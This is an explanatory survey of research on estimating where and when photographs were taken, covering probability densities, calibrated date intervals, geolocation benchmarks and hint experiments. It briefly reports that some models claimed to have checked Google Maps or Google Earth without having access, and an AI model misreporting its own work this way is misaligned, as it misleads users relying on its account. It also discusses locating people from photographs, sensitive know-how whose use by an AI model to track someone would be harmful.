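Dufour and colleagues tested the densities on street-level photographs (OpenStreetView-5M), general photographs from Flickr (YFCC) and pictures of animals and plants (iNat21). They again used the logarithmic score, based on the density each system gave to the true location. The table gives their results in bits gained over an even spread across the globe.

| Predicted shape | Street level | Flickr | Wildlife |
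|---|---|---|---|
| One round bump on the map | −26.7 | 3.6 | −2.3 |
| Up to three bumps | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Flow matching on the sphere | 8.2 | 14.8 | 9.5 |

A gain of 8.2 bits means the true location typically got about 290 times the density an even spread would give it. Some of the gain comes from knowing that people rarely take photographs in places such as mid-ocean. The single bump did worse than an even spread on two of the three collections because it was often narrow and in the wrong place. Allowing three bumps helped, though in most cases the three collapsed into one.

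The system was also accurate when it had to give one location. It named the right country for 76% of the street-level photographs, compared with 68% for an earlier system that combined cells with regression. On the Flickr pictures, a version trained for longer came within 25 km for 34%, while PlaNet did so for 14%. A retrieval system, which looks up similar photographs, was still better at fine detail. It found the right city for 20% of the street-level photographs, compared with 5% for flow matching.

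However, the accuracy and the likelihoods come from different settings. For single guesses, the researchers used guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the velocities the network predicts with and without the photograph. This shifts probability towards the highest peaks. In one comparison, guidance raised the average GeoGuessr score from 3,486 to 3,747 points, but the log-likelihood fell from about 9 bits better than an even spread to about 96 bits worse. Tuning this system for the leaderboard would therefore have made its probabilities unreliable as a measure of uncertainty.

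Even without guidance, a good likelihood doesn't prove that a model is calibrated. Testing calibration requires checking whether regions that hold 70% of the predicted probability contain the true location about 70% of the time, and the paper's measures don't include this check.

### Narrowing a search after a disaster

*Towards Generative Location Awareness for Disaster Response* (Li, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of density to locate photographs of floods and fires. People often post these without coordinates, and rescuers need to know where the photographs were taken. The system, ProbGLC, first generates a likely location by flow matching, then compares the photograph only with satellite images from within 50 km of that location.

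Li and colleagues tested it on 2,080 pairs of ground and satellite images from American hurricanes, fires, floods and tornadoes. In one set of runs, the generated location alone was never within 1 km of the true location, but it was within 200 km for 84% of photographs. Satellite matching alone placed 47% of photographs within 1 km and 76% within 200 km. The combination placed 47% and 85% within those distances, but its average error was larger than that of matching alone (156 km against 71 km). They say that its accuracy is similar to that of matching and that its main advantage is the information it gives about uncertainty.

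They propose using localizability to sort incoming photographs. Those with a high score would go straight onto a crisis map, and those with a low score would go to human analysts or prompt a drone flight over the general area. A search team could also use the size of the high-density region to decide how wide an area to search. This is a sensible use of a spread, but they tested the system on past disasters and haven't shown that the sorting works in a live one. The riskiest photographs would be those with the density concentrated in the wrong place, because the sorting rule would put them on the map unchecked.

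Localizability also depends on what the model has learned. After further training on disaster pictures, the system gave the same images higher scores. A trainer who uses localizability as a reward therefore can't treat it as a fixed property of the photograph.

### Ten guesses and one answer

A VLM does not output a probability density, but a developer can get a rough spread by asking it the same question several times with some randomness. Yi and Shan (2025), in *GeoLocSFT*, did this with Google's Gemma 3 after fine-tuning it on about 2,700 photographs with detailed geographical captions. They drew ten guesses for each photograph, then gave all ten back to the model to settle on one.

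One photograph showed geese in the cloister of Barcelona Cathedral. Four guesses were within 1 km of the cloister. Five were near Toledo Cathedral, about 550 km away, and one was near Girona, 85 km from the cloister. The model chose Toledo, the largest cluster.

Those ten guesses would have been useful as a list: Toledo 50%, Barcelona 40%, Girona 10%. A reader could have looked up the three cathedrals and found that Barcelona's is known for the geese that live in its cloister. The selection step discarded Barcelona because Toledo had one more vote, and another ten guesses could easily have reversed the order.

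Choosing the smaller cluster isn't a reliable fix either. For a photo of a windmill in Solvang, California, nine guesses were more than 8,900 km away and one was within 1 km, and the model chose the close one. For a close-up of food in Athens, only one guess was in the right city, but the model chose a place near Sarajevo.

These cases are hand-picked, but the averages show the same pattern. On 40,000 photographs from thinly populated areas, a single answer was within 200 km of the true location 38% of the time, compared with 39% for the answer chosen from ten guesses. At least one of the ten was within 200 km for 61% of the photographs, so the selection step often failed to choose a guess in the right area. Ten guesses are more likely than one to include a close guess by luck, so the gap overstates how much a reader would gain from seeing the list.

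Repeated guesses can also make a model look more certain than it is. In a test on one photograph, another VLM, Qwen 2.5 32B, gave identical coordinates all ten times. Yi and Shan suspect that it had collapsed onto one answer. If so, the lack of spread is a poor measure of how strong the evidence in the photograph was.

### The date of an object and the date of a photograph

Much of the research on dates estimates when the object in a picture was made, rather than when the photograph was taken. A photograph of a 1968 car outside an 1890 town hall could have been taken in 1968 or last week. The newest object in the frame sets the earliest possible date. To set a latest date, a checker needs something in the frame that has since disappeared, or a copy of the photograph with a known publication date.

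In *A Matter of Time*, Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer (2025) studied the first of these limits. Their dataset, TIME10k, has 10,091 images of cars, phones, ships and other objects, each labelled with the year the object first appeared. They tested 37 CLIP-type models, which measure how well an image matches a text. They had each model score every image against one caption per year, from "Was built in the year 1700" to "Was built in the year 2024", and took the best-matching year as the model's answer.

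One of the best models was off by an average of 2.6 years for cars and for mobile phones, and by about 33 years for musical instruments and weapons. The gap is partly because the phones all date from 1984 or later while the instruments span almost three centuries, so guesses about instruments could be further off. There were also only 15 weapons. An error of 2.6 years is small enough to be useful, but its direction matters, because dating a phone three years too late rules out three years in which the photograph could have been taken.

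The method's scores for all 325 years aren't probabilities, although they look like a spread. They also depend heavily on wording. With the original CLIP model, replacing the sentence with the bare year raised the average error from about 9 years to 48.

Buildings are harder to date, and accuracy varies with how famous the building is. *Beyond Memorization* (Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces YearGuessr, a benchmark of Wikipedia photographs of 55,546 buildings constructed between 1001 and 2024, and uses page views as a measure of fame. Gemini 2.0 Flash came within five years of the construction date for 24% of the most obscure buildings and 58% of the most famous. Swin-B, a vision network trained to date buildings from images, was more accurate on the obscure buildings (16%) than on the famous ones (9%).

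The opposite trends suggest that famous buildings aren't easier to date from their appearance. Many have been altered over centuries, and Gemini probably recognises them and recalls the year. That is fine for a user who wants a landmark's date, but it causes a problem when the model states its confidence, because a confidence level that is right on average would be too low for landmarks and too high for ordinary houses. Szu-Tu and colleagues asked for a single year, so their results can't show whether the models could distinguish dates they recalled from dates they estimated.

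Rebuilding makes dating a building even more different from dating a photograph of it. Gemini 1.5 Pro was off by an average of 21 years for unrenovated buildings and 57 years for rebuilt ones, though the test set contained fewer than 30 rebuilt buildings. Rebuilding may leave little original material from which to date the building, but it helps date a photograph, because a picture of the new facade must have been taken after the rebuilding.

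Faces provide a more direct way to date the photograph itself. If someone born in 1950 looks about 30, the picture is from around 1980. Paplhám and Franc (2025) use this reasoning in *Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation* to assign a probability to every year. Their system estimates who each person might be and how old they look, computes a distribution over years for each possible set of identities, and averages these distributions, weighting each by how likely that set is. They developed it on film and television stills, using release years as approximate dates, and found that combining several faces improved the estimates.

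The system can also treat a face as "unknown", in which case that face favours no year over any other. Like the "none of these" share for places, this option keeps the system from having to match a stranger to the wrong person. However, the calculation treats the faces as independent clues, so if lighting or an old lens made everyone in the frame look older, it would count that effect several times.

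### Intervals that are right on average

Historians often write a date as a range, such as "1620–1630". Schneider and Bell (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision–Language Models*, trained a system to produce ranges for 6,000 paintings, prints, drawings and sculptures made between 1401 and 2000. The ranges estimate when each work was created, not when it was photographed.

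The first stage is quantile regression. The system learns three years for each work: one with a 10% chance that the true date is earlier, one with a 50% chance and one with a 90% chance. To learn the year $q$ for a chance $\tau$, it minimises

$$L_\tau(y, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if the true year } y \text{ is later than } q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\tau$ at 0.9, the penalty for guessing a year too early is nine times the penalty for guessing a year too late. The guess with the lowest expected penalty is therefore late enough that 90% of the probability falls before it. The true date should fall between the 10% and 90% years 80% of the time, but in one version of the system it did so only 58% of the time.

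Conformal calibration corrects the shortfall. The researchers held back 600 works from the first stage and measured how far outside its interval each true date fell. They then found the margin that would have brought 80% of those dates inside their intervals and added it to both ends of every new interval. The margin was about 33 years, and coverage on a separate set of 600 works rose to 82%.

If a new work comes from the same population as the held-back ones, it is no more likely than they are to need an unusually large margin, so its interval has at least an 80% chance of containing the date. This guarantee holds even if the network predicts poorly. A system that did not use the image reached 84% coverage by giving intervals 469 years wide, out of a possible 600. Coverage is therefore only informative alongside the interval width, which was about 250 years for the system that used the image.

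The guarantee also applies only to the average over the whole population. For different centuries, the same calibrated system did this:

| Century of the work | Intervals containing the date | Average width | Average error of the middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15th | 60% | 304 years | 87 years too late |
| 16th | 78% | 263 years | 67 years too late |
| 17th | 91% | 249 years | 32 years too late |
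| 18th | 95% | 230 years | 33 years too early |
| 19th | 90% | 236 years | 44 years too early |
| 20th | 73% | 236 years | 69 years too early |

The system dates uncertain works too close to the middle of its range, so the true dates of works from either end often fall outside their intervals. In the overall average, easy works from the 18th century offset hard ones from the 15th. Someone with a 15th-century drawing would have no way of knowing that its "80%" interval is right only about 60% of the time.

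Calibrating separately for each kind of object could help with sculptures, where coverage was 73%, because a user can see that the object is a sculpture. Calibrating by century isn't possible, since the century is what the user is trying to find out. Even a correct figure for sculptures would be an average over easy and hard ones.

An interval also can't leave out dates in its middle. A shadow that fits 20 April and 22 August equally well rules out June, but any interval that contains both dates also contains June. Schneider and Bell describe a pulpit design that the model dated far too early. The catalogue dates it to 1961, but its subject and ornament belong to a much earlier period. If the catalogue is right, the sensible answer from the image alone was two candidates, an old drawing or a modern one in an old style, with very little probability for the years in between.

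## What geolocation benchmarks measure and leave out

Researchers usually test a VLM's geolocation ability by giving it a photograph and asking for one location. The best models now do very well on these tests, but the results provide much less information about whether a model can identify the other places the photograph could show.

### How close the best models come

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports some of the most impressive results. The company's researchers asked models to locate 6,000 Flickr photographs, balanced by continent, without metadata, search or other tools. The table compares the results with those of GeoGuessr players in 458 matches that Haas and colleagues had analysed earlier.

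| Model or players | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division (top 0.01%) | 151 km | |
| GeoGuessr Master Division | 174 km | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr Gold Division | 1,714 km | |

Players could turn and move around in Street View scenes, while the models got a single still frame. But the models' photographs came from Flickr, whose users photograph many things besides roads, and some of those are probably much easier to place than a random stretch of road. Anthropic has no human results for its own photographs, so the table is better evidence that the models are about as good as very strong players than it is for any exact ranking.

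The photographs also come from a public collection that the models could have seen in training. Anthropic repeated the test with pictures from after the models' knowledge cutoff and found a similar spread of results. Other testers avoid the problem by using private pictures. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, by Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues, tests nine models this way.

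Median error doesn't show how often a model is very accurate. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 placed far more photographs within 1 km of their true locations. The median also doesn't depend on how large the errors above it are. If a model with a median error of 37 km is 400 km off on a difficult photograph, moving that guess to the wrong continent wouldn't change the median.

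Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists who often locate images for their reporting, tested Anthropic's claim a month later. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, gave each model 52 photographs that nobody had published online and asked for one set of coordinates. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photographs within 25 km, and several models placed at least 10 of the 52 within 1 km. None came close to reliably finding the exact spot, which Bellingcat needs before it publishes a location.

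The answers were scored in two ways because the GeoGuessr formula gives little credit for getting the last few kilometres right. Under that formula, cutting an error from 500 km to 50 km earns about 1,260 extra points out of 5,000, while cutting it from 5 km to 500 m earns 15. The second measure, the Mean Log Score, runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the logarithm of the distance, so these two tenfold improvements count equally. The GeoGuessr score is suited to finding the region, and the Mean Log Score to identifying the street.

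Which tool ranks first can depend on the measure used. In November 2026, for *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻) tested six tools on ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each from a different country. ChatGPT had the lowest median error, at 0.39 km, followed by the open-source tool Geo-Sleuth, at 0.63 km. But by total GeoGuessr points, the commercial service GeoSeer came first and the chatbot Doubao second. Both were less precise on most pictures but more consistent across the set. The fact-checkers warn that, with only ten photographs and a single run, luck could have had a large effect on the results.

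### The pub and the Ferris wheel

One of Anthropic's photographs showed a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town. Mythos 5 combined the name with other clues and placed it correctly. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both focused on a better-known Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, while Opus 5 went back and forth in its reasoning before choosing Melbourne, Australia.

The two pubs share a name, so the name can't distinguish them. The better-known one should get a higher prior, since more people probably photograph it, but the models gave fame too much weight or the rest of the picture too little. Anthropic attributes Mythos 5's success to better vision and wider knowledge of the world, and either could supply the evidence needed to tell the pubs apart.

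The distance score counts both failures as misses of more than 10,000 km, about 11,300 km for Wellington and 10,300 km for Melbourne. Sonnet 5 would have received the same score if it had written "Wellington, but there is also a Stags Head in Cape Town", even though a reader could then have compared photographs of the two pubs in a minute. Opus 5 was right to doubt New Zealand, but because it had to give one answer, it only moved its guess to a third country.

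Bellingcat found a similar mistake in August 2025. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, which the Global Investigative Journalism Network reprinted from Bellingcat, describes a photograph of a beach hotel in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models correctly chose the Netherlands, but many then named Scheveningen, another Dutch seaside town, where the Ferris wheel stands on a pier. The wheel's position in the photograph distinguishes the two towns, so a model that listed both and mentioned the pier would have given the reader enough to choose between them.

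Google's AI Mode was the only tool to name Noordwijk. GPT-5, in its Thinking and Pro versions, chose a beach in France.

### Which photographs get into a test

Before testing, researchers usually remove pictures that nobody could locate. Anthropic, for example, removed close-ups and vector art. The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open source AI geolocation to near parity* describes a set of 1,142 images that was filtered more strictly than earlier collections and also excludes images that are easy to locate.

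The filtering in EarthWhere, a benchmark of 810 images, goes further. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Where on Earth?*, built one part of it from 8,041 images that people had already tried to locate in an online game. They used open-weight models to discard easy pictures, such as those with national flags, and pictures that offered few clues. From the remaining 680, they kept the 500 on which human players had scored best. An image that fits three countries equally well would tend to produce low human scores, so this last step makes it less likely to be kept.

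The second part of EarthWhere consists of 310 images from YouTube and Bilibili videos in which somebody works out a location step by step. EarthWhere includes only videos that reveal the answer at the end. This guarantees a correct location to score against, but it also selects for puzzles that somebody managed to solve, sometimes with a hint about when the picture was taken or on what journey.

Some researchers remove few photographs for lacking geographic information. In *From Pixels to Places*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) built IMAGEO-Bench from 6,152 street scenes from around the world, 2,929 pictures of places in the United States such as restaurants, hotels and parks, and 220 private photographs. They excluded street scenes with glare, reflections or poor image quality, but their check for pictures without enough geographic information removed only 26. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median error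 of 4 km on the street scenes and 150 km on the American set, which includes many indoor pictures. It named the right state for about half of the American set.

Some of those American photographs must contain too little evidence to locate, since one chain restaurant can look much like another inside. But nobody has labelled which ones, so an average over the set combines errors caused by a lack of evidence in the photograph with errors caused by a lack of knowledge in the model, and only the second kind is a failure of the model.

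The Paper tried to separate difficulty from performance by having its fact-checkers rate each photograph beforehand. They rated a road near Lake Turkana in Kenya the hardest and a Los Angeles street with a bus-stop sign and a landmark building the easiest. The Los Angeles street came only seventh of ten in the tools' combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. The tools did best on a photograph from Spain that the fact-checkers had rated as moderately difficult, which all six placed within 1 km. Ten photographs provide only anecdotal evidence, but these results are one more reason to have human experts, rather than the models' errors, decide which places each photograph fits.

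### One answer, with or without a confidence

The scoring has the same gap as the image selection. The research group Epoch AI describes another benchmark, GeoBench, in which a model must give one country and one pair of coordinates. Bellingcat and The Paper asked for one pair of coordinates, and Li and colleagues ask for one address and one pair of coordinates. None of these tests gives a model credit for ranking the true place second.

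Evaluations sometimes score only part of what a tool produces. Geo-Sleuth, for example, ranks a list of candidate places and writes a report with an error radius, supporting images and a confidence rating, but the paper scored only the coordinates.

Qian and colleagues give partial credit for some of their street-level questions. They split the correct answer into levels, from country down to street, and count how many levels the model gets right in a row, starting from the top. Suppose the model is told that the picture is from China, which leaves five levels from province to street. An answer with the right province and city but the wrong county scores 2 out of 5, or 0.4. This rewards a model for what it knows, but an answer that stops at the city also scores 0.4, so adding an invented street doesn't lower the score. And a model that confuses two similar provinces scores 0, even if it named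 the correct one as a close second.

Their country questions come closer to a differential answer because each lists four candidates, with the wrong ones usually drawn from neighbouring countries. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 68% of the time. But the researchers recorded only the choice, so their results don't distinguish a model that was undecided between two neighbours from one that was sure.

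In one documented error, the open-weight model GLM-4.5V identified the correct territory from the shape of a coastline, then rejected it on grounds that contradicted its own reasoning. The correct answer was among its candidates until the last step, but the score doesn't distinguish this error from a wild guess.

Li and colleagues ask models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. For GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, higher ratings generally went with more accurate answers. But the ratings are hard to compare across models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most confident of the ten models and o3 the least, although their median errors on street scenes were 4 km and 8 km. An editor who trusted only ratings of 5 would have ignored many good answers from o3.

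These ratings can't be tested for calibration in the usual sense, because a 4 on the 1-to-5 scale doesn't correspond to any probability. It is also unclear which part of an answer a single rating should refer to. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 92% of the street scenes and the right city for 44%. A model with that record should be confident about the country and doubtful about the city, which a single rating can't show.

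*GeoGuessBench* (not to be confused with *GeoGuesser Bench*), a small unsigned leaderboard, lists the average confidence of 15 models on street-level photographs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 100% confidence and named the right country 90% of the time, while o3 averaged 69% and was right 93% of the time. If the confidence refers to the country, Gemini 2.5 Pro was overconfident and o3 was badly underconfident. A hobby project with about 100 photographs is weak evidence by itself, but the contrast between the two models matches the one in IMAGEO-Bench. The two models are also nearly equal in accuracy but far apart in calibration, which shows that location accuracy is a poor guide to calibration.

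Models can also express doubt by refusing to answer, but they rarely do. In Bellingcat's October 2026 test, GeoSeer's fast version rejected four of the 52 photographs as unsuitable for geolocation, and Mistral's model declined one for insufficient information. Kimi K2.6 failed to give coordinates for one photograph and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly timed out on another, but neither failure is evidence of doubt. Bellingcat's 2025 scale gave 0 out of 10 to a model that made no attempt, and Li and colleagues count any unusable answer as an identification failure. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), which compares 25 models on four datasets, also accounts for failures to respond. An answer may be missing because the model sensibly declined to locate a blank wall, because of a technical fault or because of a privacy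 rule, and readers can't distinguish these causes from a count of missing answers.

### Looking around before answering

*GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) lets models look for more evidence in Street View, as a person who can't decide between two places usually would. The model starts at one of 1,200 points in 100 cities and may take up to eight actions, such as turning, looking up or moving along the road, before it submits a location. It also gives its best guess after each action.

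Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 119 km and named the right city 40% of the time when it was given four views from the starting point stitched into one image. When it could choose where to look, its median error fell to 5 km and it named the right city 50% of the time. Six volunteers, all beginners or intermediate players, had a median error of 996 km with the same interface. The models easily beat these casual players, but the test didn't include experts.

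A starting view may not contain enough evidence to identify a location even when the wider scene does, such as a street sign the model can reach by walking to the corner. GeoAgent is one of the few tests that reward a model for finding the missing clue. Searching well requires knowing which clue would distinguish the candidate locations, and the models were weaker at this. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the models seldom recovered from a wrong first guess. Average error stopped falling after about five actions and sometimes rose, and removing the eight-action limit brought no meaningful gain. They describe this as confirmation bias, in which the model treats each new view as support for the place it has already chosen.

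They measure progress by comparing the distance of each guess, $d_k$, with the distance of the first, $d_1$:

$$\text{improvement}_k = \left(1 - \frac{d_k}{d_1}\right) \times 100$$

A model that starts 100 km off and ends 20 km off has improved by 80%. This measure changes only when the pin moves. Suppose a model puts Galicia first at 55% and northern Portugal second at 45%, then finds a signpost that raises Galicia to 95%. Its pin stays where it was, so its improvement is 0, even though it found useful evidence that nearly ruled out northern Portugal. Asking for two candidates with probabilities after every action would have shown this change in confidence, and whether the models that kept their first guess ever considered an alternative.

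Web search has a similar weakness. It slightly lowered accuracy on average on EarthWhere's country questions, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13%. Qian and colleagues think these images contain too few details that are useful to look up. On the street-level questions with written answers, where models can search for signs and shopfronts, scores rose by about 6.5% in relative terms. The Paper's fact-checkers warn from experience that once the candidate is wrong, searching can easily turn up more and more misleading material. The models in both studies could have searched for evidence against their first choice, but the scoring didn't encourage it.

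### Marking the reasons

A differential answer must also give the evidence that separates the candidates, and two benchmarks are meant to score this. For EarthWhere's street-level images, seven PhD students checked 861 visible clues that the people in the videos had used, such as road markings and types of pole. A model gets credit for each clue it uses, with more credit for clues that contribute more to finding the place.

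The weights are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a shared result among those who produced it. The researchers use a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to estimate how good an answer could be with each possible subset of the clues. A clue's weight is the average amount it raises that score, across every order in which the clues could be added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer could score 0.3 with eucalyptus trees alone, 0.2 with signposts alone, and 0.9 with both. The trees add 0.3 if they come first and 0.7 if they come second, so their weight is 0.5. The signposts add 0.2 or 0.6, so their weight is 0.4.

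Unlike a count of clues, this weighting reflects that a clue can be nearly worthless alone and decisive in combination with others. A blue sky would get a weight close to 0. But the weights rest on one model's estimate of what each subset of clues could support, and the resulting score correlates only weakly with accuracy (0.12 to 0.39 for the models tested). Qian and colleagues observe that models often use several clues correctly but miss the decisive one. They also point out that only a summary of GPT-5's reasoning is available, which lowers its score for reasons unrelated to geography.

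GeoRC, the benchmark by Talreja and colleagues, has the most detailed human explanations. Three GeoGuessr experts, including Casapu, wrote 800 reasoning chains for 500 Street View scenes. Each chain lists visible clues and the region each one points to, then gives a conclusion. All three experts wrote chains for 150 of the scenes so that the researchers could measure how much experts agree with each other, and they divided the other 350 among themselves.

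To score a model's chain, a language model compares each of its points with the whole expert chain and gives a mark out of 100 for how closely the evidence matches. The average is the precision $P$. The judge then does the reverse, checking how well each of the expert's points is covered by the model's chain, and that average is the recall $R$. The final score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

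Suppose a model gives four clues that score 100, 50, 0 and 0 against the expert's, for a precision of 37.5. If the expert's three clues score 100, 50 and 0 against the model's, recall is 50 and the final score is about 43. Padding the chain with remarks about the weather lowers precision, and giving only one good clue lowers recall.

| Who wrote the chain | Agreement with an expert (F1) | Right country |
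|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 57 | 90–97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 42 | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 29 | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 24 | 58% |
| Text model told the place but not shown the image | 18 | |

Two experts looking at the same scene score only 57 out of 100 for agreement, because each picks out a few sufficient clues and leaves the rest. The realistic target is therefore 57. The last row is a control in which a language model was told the country and city but never saw the picture, so it made up plausible clues. Llama 3.2 scored only slightly better. GPT-4.1 gave the best explanations of any model but named the right country less often than GPT-5 or the Gemini models, which is a good reason to score explanations separately from locations.

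The judge's marks for individual chains differ from those of human graders by about 12 points on average, nearly as much as the gap between the experts and the best model. These errors mostly cancel over hundreds of chains, so the gap in the averages is probably real, but a single mark is too imprecise for a trainer to rely on.

Talreja and colleagues also read the models' low-scoring chains and found that, unlike the experts, the models rarely kept several countries under consideration. Casapu told Georgia Tech that he starts with roads and electricity poles, which are often uniform across a country, and turns to vegetation and architecture once he has narrowed down the country. The models typically named a place at once and used the remaining steps to justify it. GPT-5, for example, took French-language signage and hills like the foothills of the Alps or the Jura as evidence for south-eastern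 France, but the photograph was taken in Switzerland, which has all of these. Some models claimed to have checked Google Maps or Google Earth, though they had access to neither.

The instructions may account for part of this difference. The researchers asked the experts to state their uncertainty and gave them a sample sentence that leans slightly towards South Africa but leaves Australia open. They told the VLMs to guess a country and city and to identify the evidence for their decision. A model that follows those instructions will commit to a place and justify it. The comparison therefore shows how models behave when asked for a guess, which is how most people ask, but not whether they could keep several countries open if asked to. A written chain also cannot confirm Hays's suspicion that the models recognise the country first.

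Graders skip the conclusion of the chain, where the experts state their uncertainty and where the difference would show. They also judge only whether the visible feature matches, not whether it supports the stated region, so "white outer lines typical of Africa" agrees fully with "white outer lines typical of the Middle East". This makes the marking more consistent, but a model could earn full marks for noticing the right lines while drawing the wrong conclusion from them. GeoRC contains hundreds of expert conclusions that resemble differential answers without probabilities, but no one has yet scored a model against them.

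### What a single coordinate is good for

Testers have sound reasons to ask for one pin. Anyone with the true coordinates can calculate the error and get the same number. Written answers need a judge, and even EarthWhere's place names, which are much simpler than reasoning chains, needed a language model to decide whether two names matched. Asking for a pin also lets testers compare very different systems. Bellingcat could compare chatbots with GeoCLIP, a model that outputs locations but no text. And a model can't raise its score by listing ten cities in case one is right.

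Removing pictures that nobody can place is reasonable too, if the aim is to measure skill, because a close-up of a leaf adds the same noise to every model's score. Anthropic wanted to know how well a model could help someone track a person down, and such pictures don't add to that threat. Even for that purpose, though, a test that counts only the first guess may understate how useful the model is to someone with bad intentions, because a person given three candidate places can check them all.

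A tester could still score the top candidate by distance, and separately score the probabilities on the rest of the list. EarthWhere's country questions would need the smallest change, because each already has four options and exactly one correct answer. Suppose three models are each right 68.4% of the time, like Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for simplicity that every question is equally hard for them. They would tie on today's leaderboard, but their average Brier scores, in the form where higher is better, would depend on the probabilities they gave. A model that always gives its first choice 100% would score 0.37. One that gives its first choice 68.4% and splits the rest evenly among the other three options would score 0.50. One that gives the remaining 31.6% to its second choice would score 0.57, if that choice is always correct when the first is wrong.

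Such a test would still be easier than a real provenance question, because the test supplies the candidate answers. A model that would never generate Cape Town as a candidate on its own can still assign it a 30% probability when it is one of four options.

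## Controlled experiments with thin or misleading evidence

Experimenters can test whether a model's answers depend on the evidence by changing one thing, such as a hint from the user or the wording of a sign in the photograph, and keeping everything else the same. An average benchmark score doesn't show this. If a model weighs evidence well, its answer should change a lot when a strong clue changes and very little when a weak one does. It should also become less confident when a useful clue is removed.

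### A hint that is true but imprecise

People who ask where a photograph was taken often mention roughly where they were at the time. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested what models do with this information. One of the researchers had photographed a building while travelling, and a VLM had misidentified it as a more famous building a few hundred metres away. This mistake would barely affect a distance score, but it misleads anyone who wants to know what they are looking at.

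The first task, GeoHint, uses street-level photographs from 109 sites in 30 cities. Each site has a "context ladder", a set of real places between 0.5 and 6 km away. The places also differ in how often people use them to describe their own location. A text-only model rated this from 0 to 5 without seeing the photographs. The rating is different from fame, since many people may read about an unusual museum that nobody uses to give directions.

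Five models then received each photograph with the sentence "I took this photo near X". The photograph stayed the same while X changed, and the models had to name a city, a neighbourhood and a building. Every hint was true, but some were much less precise than others.

The models gave the hint itself as the neighbourhood or building in 27% of answers when it was 0.5 to 1.5 km away, 22% at 1.5 to 3 km, and 25% at 3 to 6 km. How commonly people navigate by the place made almost no difference either (24% for the most used places and 23% for the least used). But relying on the hint led to larger errors as its distance grew, with the typical error about 2.8 times as large at 6 km as at 0.5 km.

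A model can't infer from a name how far away the photographer was standing, so treating near and far hints alike is hard to fault. Zhang and Wang are more critical of the second result, because a model can infer from a name whether people navigate by the place. It is less clear how the model should use that inference, since someone who mentions an obscure chapel may well be standing next to it, which would be a reason to rely on the hint more.

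The picture made a much bigger difference. Zhang and Wang called a site legible if at least half of the models' answers without a hint were within 1 km of it. 44 sites were legible and 65 were not. The table shows the median ratio of the answer's error to the hint's distance from the site. A ratio of 1 means the answer was as far off as the hint.

| Distance of the hint | Illegible sites | Legible sites |
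|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.5 km | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 1.5–3 km | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 3–6 km | 0.90 | 0.24 |

Zhang and Wang conclude that at illegible sites "the answer is the hint". This is a little too strong, because the models named the hint in only 30% of their answers there. Those copied answers are enough to make the median exactly 1.00 if the other errors fall about equally above and below the hint's distance. At legible sites, the models clearly relied heavily on the picture and largely corrected for a distant hint.

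Relying on the hint is also reasonable when the picture offers nothing else. A good answer would spread its probability over the area around the hint and say that the picture doesn't narrow it down further. The models couldn't answer that way because the instructions prohibited "unknown" and required a specific building. When a more permissive prompt allowed "unknown", 44% of responses named no building. The high rate of copying is therefore partly due to the required answer format.

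For most of the models, a nearby hint improved accuracy or made little difference. But at legible sites, Gemini 3.6 Flash placed 8.4 percentage points fewer answers within 1 km with a true hint than without one. Three models at first appeared to do worse with a hint. However, Zhang and Wang had sorted the sites using a median of only five answers per site, so some sites counted as legible by luck, which inflated the no-hint results. After they corrected for this, only Gemini still did worse with a hint.

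They also found that converting place names into coordinates can distort the scores. The coordinates used for "Paris" were 0.76 km from one of their sites, so every answer that said only "Paris" counted as correct to within 1 km. This inflated the site's score by about 21 points until they stopped counting city-level answers. Using the uncorrected score as a training reward would have rewarded the model for answering only "Paris".

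### Warning the model about the hint

Zhang and Wang next told the models that the user's location might be inaccurate and that they should rely mainly on what they saw. The models then copied the hint less often, with the rate falling from 29% to 21% at illegible sites and from 19% to 13% at legible ones. Accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points at legible sites but by only half a point at illegible ones, a change that could easily be chance.

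A warning can make a model rely less on a hint, but it doesn't give the model any other evidence to use instead. The warning also made the answers vaguer, and the share that could be matched to a particular building fell from 27.9% to 24.7%. Because every hint was true, a model that followed the warning when the picture was unreadable was discarding its best evidence.

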